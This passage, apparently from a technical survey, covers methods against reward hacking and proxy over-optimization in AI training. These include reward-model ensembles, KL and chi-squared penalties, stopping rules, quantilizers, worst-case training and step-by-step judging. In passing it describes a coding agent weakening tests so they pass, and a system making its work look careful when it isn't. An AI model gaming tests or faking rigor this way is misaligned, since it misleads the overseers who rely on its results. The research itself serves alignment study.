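An ensemble is a group of reward models that developers train separately and then combine, for example by using the average score or the lowest one. It helps only if its members make different mistakes. In the earlier example, every answer in the training data had one useful fact per 100 words. One reward model might give a point per fact, another a point per 100 words, and a third half a point for each. All three agree on the training data, but a 10,000-word answer with no useful facts would get 0, 100 and 50 points, so using the lowest score avoids rewarding it. If the training method instead leads all three models to split the credit equally, they all give that answer 50 points, and combining their scores doesn't correct the mistake.

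Liu and colleagues tested an ensemble while training a language model, using a reward model with 8 billion parameters as the true reward. The ensemble raised the true reward by 0.15 points over the starting model, while two methods that restrain the policy, described below, raised it by 0.35 and 0.54. Yet the ensemble raised the proxy reward the most of the three. This is a single experiment, but it fits the view that reward models trained on the same limited data share many of their errors.

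### Changing the proxy as training goes on

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose that the designer keep replacing the proxy. At each stage, the designer rewards the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning those where another unit of resources adds most to the true reward. In the recommendation example, revenue and engagement start with a sensitivity of 0.17 each, and diversity and well-being with 0.08, so the designer first rewards revenue and engagement. When all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and the designer stops, with the best possible total of 20. Revenue and engagement were therefore the right proxy at first but should have been replaced later.

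Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the rule improves the true reward under three main assumptions. First, the system must not waste resources, so it lowers an unrewarded attribute only to raise a rewarded one. Without this assumption, it could destroy all diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, and the safest choice would be to switch it off immediately. Second, the system must change the world slowly enough for the designer to react. Third, it must let the designer change its reward.

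They also consider a system that leaves every unrewarded attribute unchanged. With diversity and well-being fixed at 6, revenue and engagement can rise only to 3.7 each, for a total of 19.5. This is much better than the 14.1 from unrestricted optimization, but the system has to avoid affecting things that nobody has listed. If the designer combines this restriction with updating, and always rewards the most sensitive and the least sensitive attributes, the system converges to the best outcome.

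Neth objects that a designer who could follow this rule would hardly need a proxy, because calculating the sensitivities requires knowing how the true reward responds to every attribute, including community well-being. Neth considers a weaker rule, which is to stop when things get worse, look for a better proxy and start again. This requires knowing only whether the true reward is rising or falling, but even that may be hard to tell if the harm appears late or has other causes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proofs support the view that omission causes the harm, since in their model a proxy with only two attributes is enough if the designer keeps choosing the right two. The proofs give no evidence that anyone could do this for a real system.

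### Penalties on KL divergence

Other remedies keep the same reward but limit how hard the system optimizes it. The most common is a penalty on KL divergence from the original model. Gao and colleagues varied the strength of this penalty in their gold reward model experiments, using a policy and a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given KL divergence, a stronger penalty raised the proxy reward but didn't measurably improve the gold reward. The penalty only made training settle earlier, so it affected the gold reward in the same way as stopping early.

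A KL penalty can therefore prevent a fall in true reward without raising the peak. In the same experiments, larger proxy reward models did raise the peak, which suggests that its height depends on the quality of the reward and that limiting optimization only stops the system from going past it. Gao and colleagues warn that their result for the KL penalty may depend heavily on their training settings. Their algorithm also limits how far each update moves from a recent version of the policy, and this seemed to reduce over-optimization more than the explicit penalty did, for reasons they don't know.

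### A rule for when to stop

Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from the angle between the true reward and the proxy. Suppose the designer knows only that the true reward's direction lies within an angle θ of the proxy's. If training moves the policy at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, the angle to the true reward's direction could be as large as φ + θ. The true reward can't fall while this sum is below 90°. The rule is therefore to stop as soon as φ exceeds 90° − θ.

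The stopping rule can help or hurt in the example of the robot whose true rewards were 3 for cleaning the attic and 1 for the kitchen. With a proxy of 3 and −1, θ is 37 degrees, so training should stop when φ exceeds 53. Once the robot always cleans the attic, it can raise the proxy only by neglecting the kitchen, a move at 72 degrees. The rule stops training there, at a true reward of 3.33 instead of 3. With a proxy of 3 and 0.2, θ is 15 degrees and the limit is 75. The next move, cleaning the kitchen more often, is at 86 degrees, so the rule stops training at a true reward of 3.53, although continuing would have raised it to 4. The rule has to stop training in both cases because, given the proxy and the angle, the kitchen's true value could be positive or negative.

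In the generated mazes, trees and random environments, the rule prevented every fall in true reward, but it lost 10 to 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. In related experiments without the rule, the average fall was only about 1 to 3 percent of the range of possible returns, so the rule probably lost more reward than it saved. Karwowski and colleagues recommend it for cases where avoiding a fall is essential. They also suggest combining it with updates to the proxy, by using the rule to decide when to collect more information about the true reward. The designer has to supply θ, and if the true angle is larger, the guarantee no longer holds.

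### Choosing at random from the best answers

A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits the search by starting from a base policy that people consider reasonably safe. It ranks that policy's possible answers by proxy reward and picks at random from the top 1 percent, or some other fraction. With a 1 percent cutoff, no answer can become more than 100 times as likely as it was under the base policy. If one in a million of the base policy's answers is disastrous, at most one in 10,000 of the quantilizer's answers will be, even if disastrous answers get the highest proxy reward. A system that always picked the highest-scoring answer would choose a disastrous one whenever it was available.

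The guarantee doesn't require knowing where the proxy is wrong, but it does require a base policy that almost never does serious harm. The quantilizer also often misses the best answers, since it is as likely to pick the worst of the top 1 percent as the best. It has to choose among whole plans, because if it made 50 decisions in a row this way, a sequence of them could become up to 100⁵⁰ times as likely as under the base policy, which would make the guarantee worthless.

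### Staying where the proxy works

Laidlaw and colleagues connect the strength of the restraint to the quality of the proxy. Their definition of a reasonable proxy requires only a positive correlation, r, with the true reward in the situations that a base policy encounters. If we measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy, then

proxy = r · true reward + √(1 − r²) · error

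where the error has no correlation with the true reward under the base policy. Training can move the policy to places where the average error is higher. How much higher depends on how far its visit counts have shifted, which the chi-squared divergence measures:

χ² = Σ (new share − old share)² / old share

Here a share is the fraction of all discounted visits that go to one state-action pair. The average error can rise by at most √χ², so the true reward must rise by at least

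(proxy gain − √(1 − r²) · √χ²) / r

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train the policy to maximize the proxy reward minus a multiple of √χ². This penalty can be smaller when the proxy is better, and a perfect proxy needs no penalty.

This penalty detects cases that a KL penalty misses. In the earlier example with heavy-tailed errors, a policy produced answers with huge scores once in a thousand attempts instead of once in a billion. Its KL divergence was only 0.013, but its χ² divergence was about 1,000. Even with a correlation of 0.9, the penalty is about 14 standard deviations, while the proxy gain is less than 2. Comparing visit counts also detects changes that comparing actions can miss. For example, a driver who steers one degree further left at every moment takes almost the same actions as before but soon leaves the road.

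Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty on traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and a language model. In all four, penalizing changes in visit counts led to a higher true reward than penalizing changes in actions. The chi-squared version often did better than KL and was less sensitive to the strength of the penalty. These results suggest that the form of the penalty matters as well as its strength. They don't contradict Gao and colleagues, who tested only a KL penalty.

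The method prevents real novelty, because χ² becomes infinite if the trained policy ever visits a state that the base policy never visits. A Go program restrained this way, with human play as its base policy, could never make a move that no human would consider.

### Training against the worst plausible reward

Liu and colleagues (2026) take the definition one step further. They assume that the true reward could be any reward with correlation r to the proxy, and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of these. If g is the proxy gain, the worst possible change in true reward, again in standard deviations, is

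r · g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²)

Suppose r is 0.6 and two policies each raise the proxy by 1. If the first policy has a χ² of 1.25, its true reward must rise by at least 0.2. If the second has a χ² of 5, its true reward could fall by 1, so only the first is safe to prefer to the base policy.

Liu and colleagues compared this method with the penalty of Laidlaw and colleagues in the four environments just mentioned and a fifth, a simple grid where a robot waters tomatoes and the proxy gives an undeserved bonus for standing at a sprinkler. Both methods estimate visit counts with a network that learns to distinguish the two policies' behaviour, so they also tested the older penalty with a more thoroughly trained network. The table shows the true reward, where higher is better.

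| Environment | Base policy | Penalty on visit counts | Same penalty, better estimates | Worst-case training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −799 | −750 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.1 | −11.0 |
| Blood sugar (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.3 | −48.2 |
| Tomatoes | 6.0 | 9.1 | 8.0 | 8.2 |
| Language model | 16.0 | 16.5 | not tested | 16.3 |

Worst-case training beat the base policy in all five environments, while the original penalty did worse than the base policy in the pandemic simulation. But the original penalty earned more true reward than worst-case training in three of the five. In the other two, better estimates of the visit counts gave almost the same improvement as worst-case training. The comparison also favours the original penalty, because its strength was chosen to work best under the true reward, which a designer normally wouldn't know.

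The largest differences are in the worst case. On a scale where the base policy scores 0, the worst-case return improved from about −19,600 to −268 in traffic and from −1.84 to −0.10 for the language model. All five worst-case returns are still negative, so the theory doesn't guarantee that the new policies are better than the base policy, although they were better in the experiments.

The results also depend heavily on r, which the designer has to guess. In the tomato environment, the base policy had a true reward of 6.0. Training raised it to 8.2 with r set to 0.4, but lowered it to 0.1 with r at 0.1 and to 0.2 with r at 0.7. Under Marklund and colleagues' Goldilocks' Law, some amount of optimization pressure is right, but here a moderate error in choosing it was worse than not training at all.

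A variant of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration, with unknown weights. In the pandemic simulation it reached a true reward of −9.9, the best of any method. When Liu and colleagues considered only rewards built from the proxy's own features, the variant guaranteed a gain of 0.65 standard deviations in the pandemic simulation and 0.20 in traffic. When they used the true reward's features instead, which in the pandemic simulation added the political cost that the proxy left out, the variant could lose 0.17 and 0.12 standard deviations, respectively. This strongly supports the view that coverage matters, because even a method designed for the worst case protects only against the errors its designer has allowed for.

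### Rewarding the method instead of the result

A process-based reward scores each step of the work instead of the result. A judge who reads every step can mark down a lucky guess that a checker of final answers would accept. This remedy makes sense if systems game rewards by reaching the right output in the wrong way.

In the strictest form of this approach, the system optimizes only the score for its current step, which amounts to setting the discount factor to 0. A coding agent that is rewarded when its program passes the tests could gain by weakening them first. If the agent is instead scored only on a judge's opinion of each edit, weakening the tests earns reward only if the judge approves of it. Karwowski and colleagues found that true reward fell less severely for shortsighted agents, which gives this idea some support, although their experiments did not involve judging steps.

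The judge then has to supply the foresight that the system lacks. With a discount factor of 0, the toy heater never heats a cold room, because the penalty for heating comes now and the warmth comes at the next step. The judge would have to reward it for switching on, and so would already have to know that switching on is a good idea. This is easy for the heater, but if expert players had scored AlphaZero's moves one by one, they might have marked down the strange moves that won games.

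Step scores are also proxies, and a system may learn to make its work look careful when it isn't, as the legal model did with citations. Small errors add up over a long task. A judge who wrongly rejects 2 percent of valid steps will reject 18 percent of valid ten-step arguments and 87 percent of valid hundred-step ones, so a system might learn to avoid long arguments even when they are correct. Lean avoids these problems because it checks every step exactly and accepts any valid proof of the theorem, but few tasks outside mathematics have such a precise definition of a valid step.
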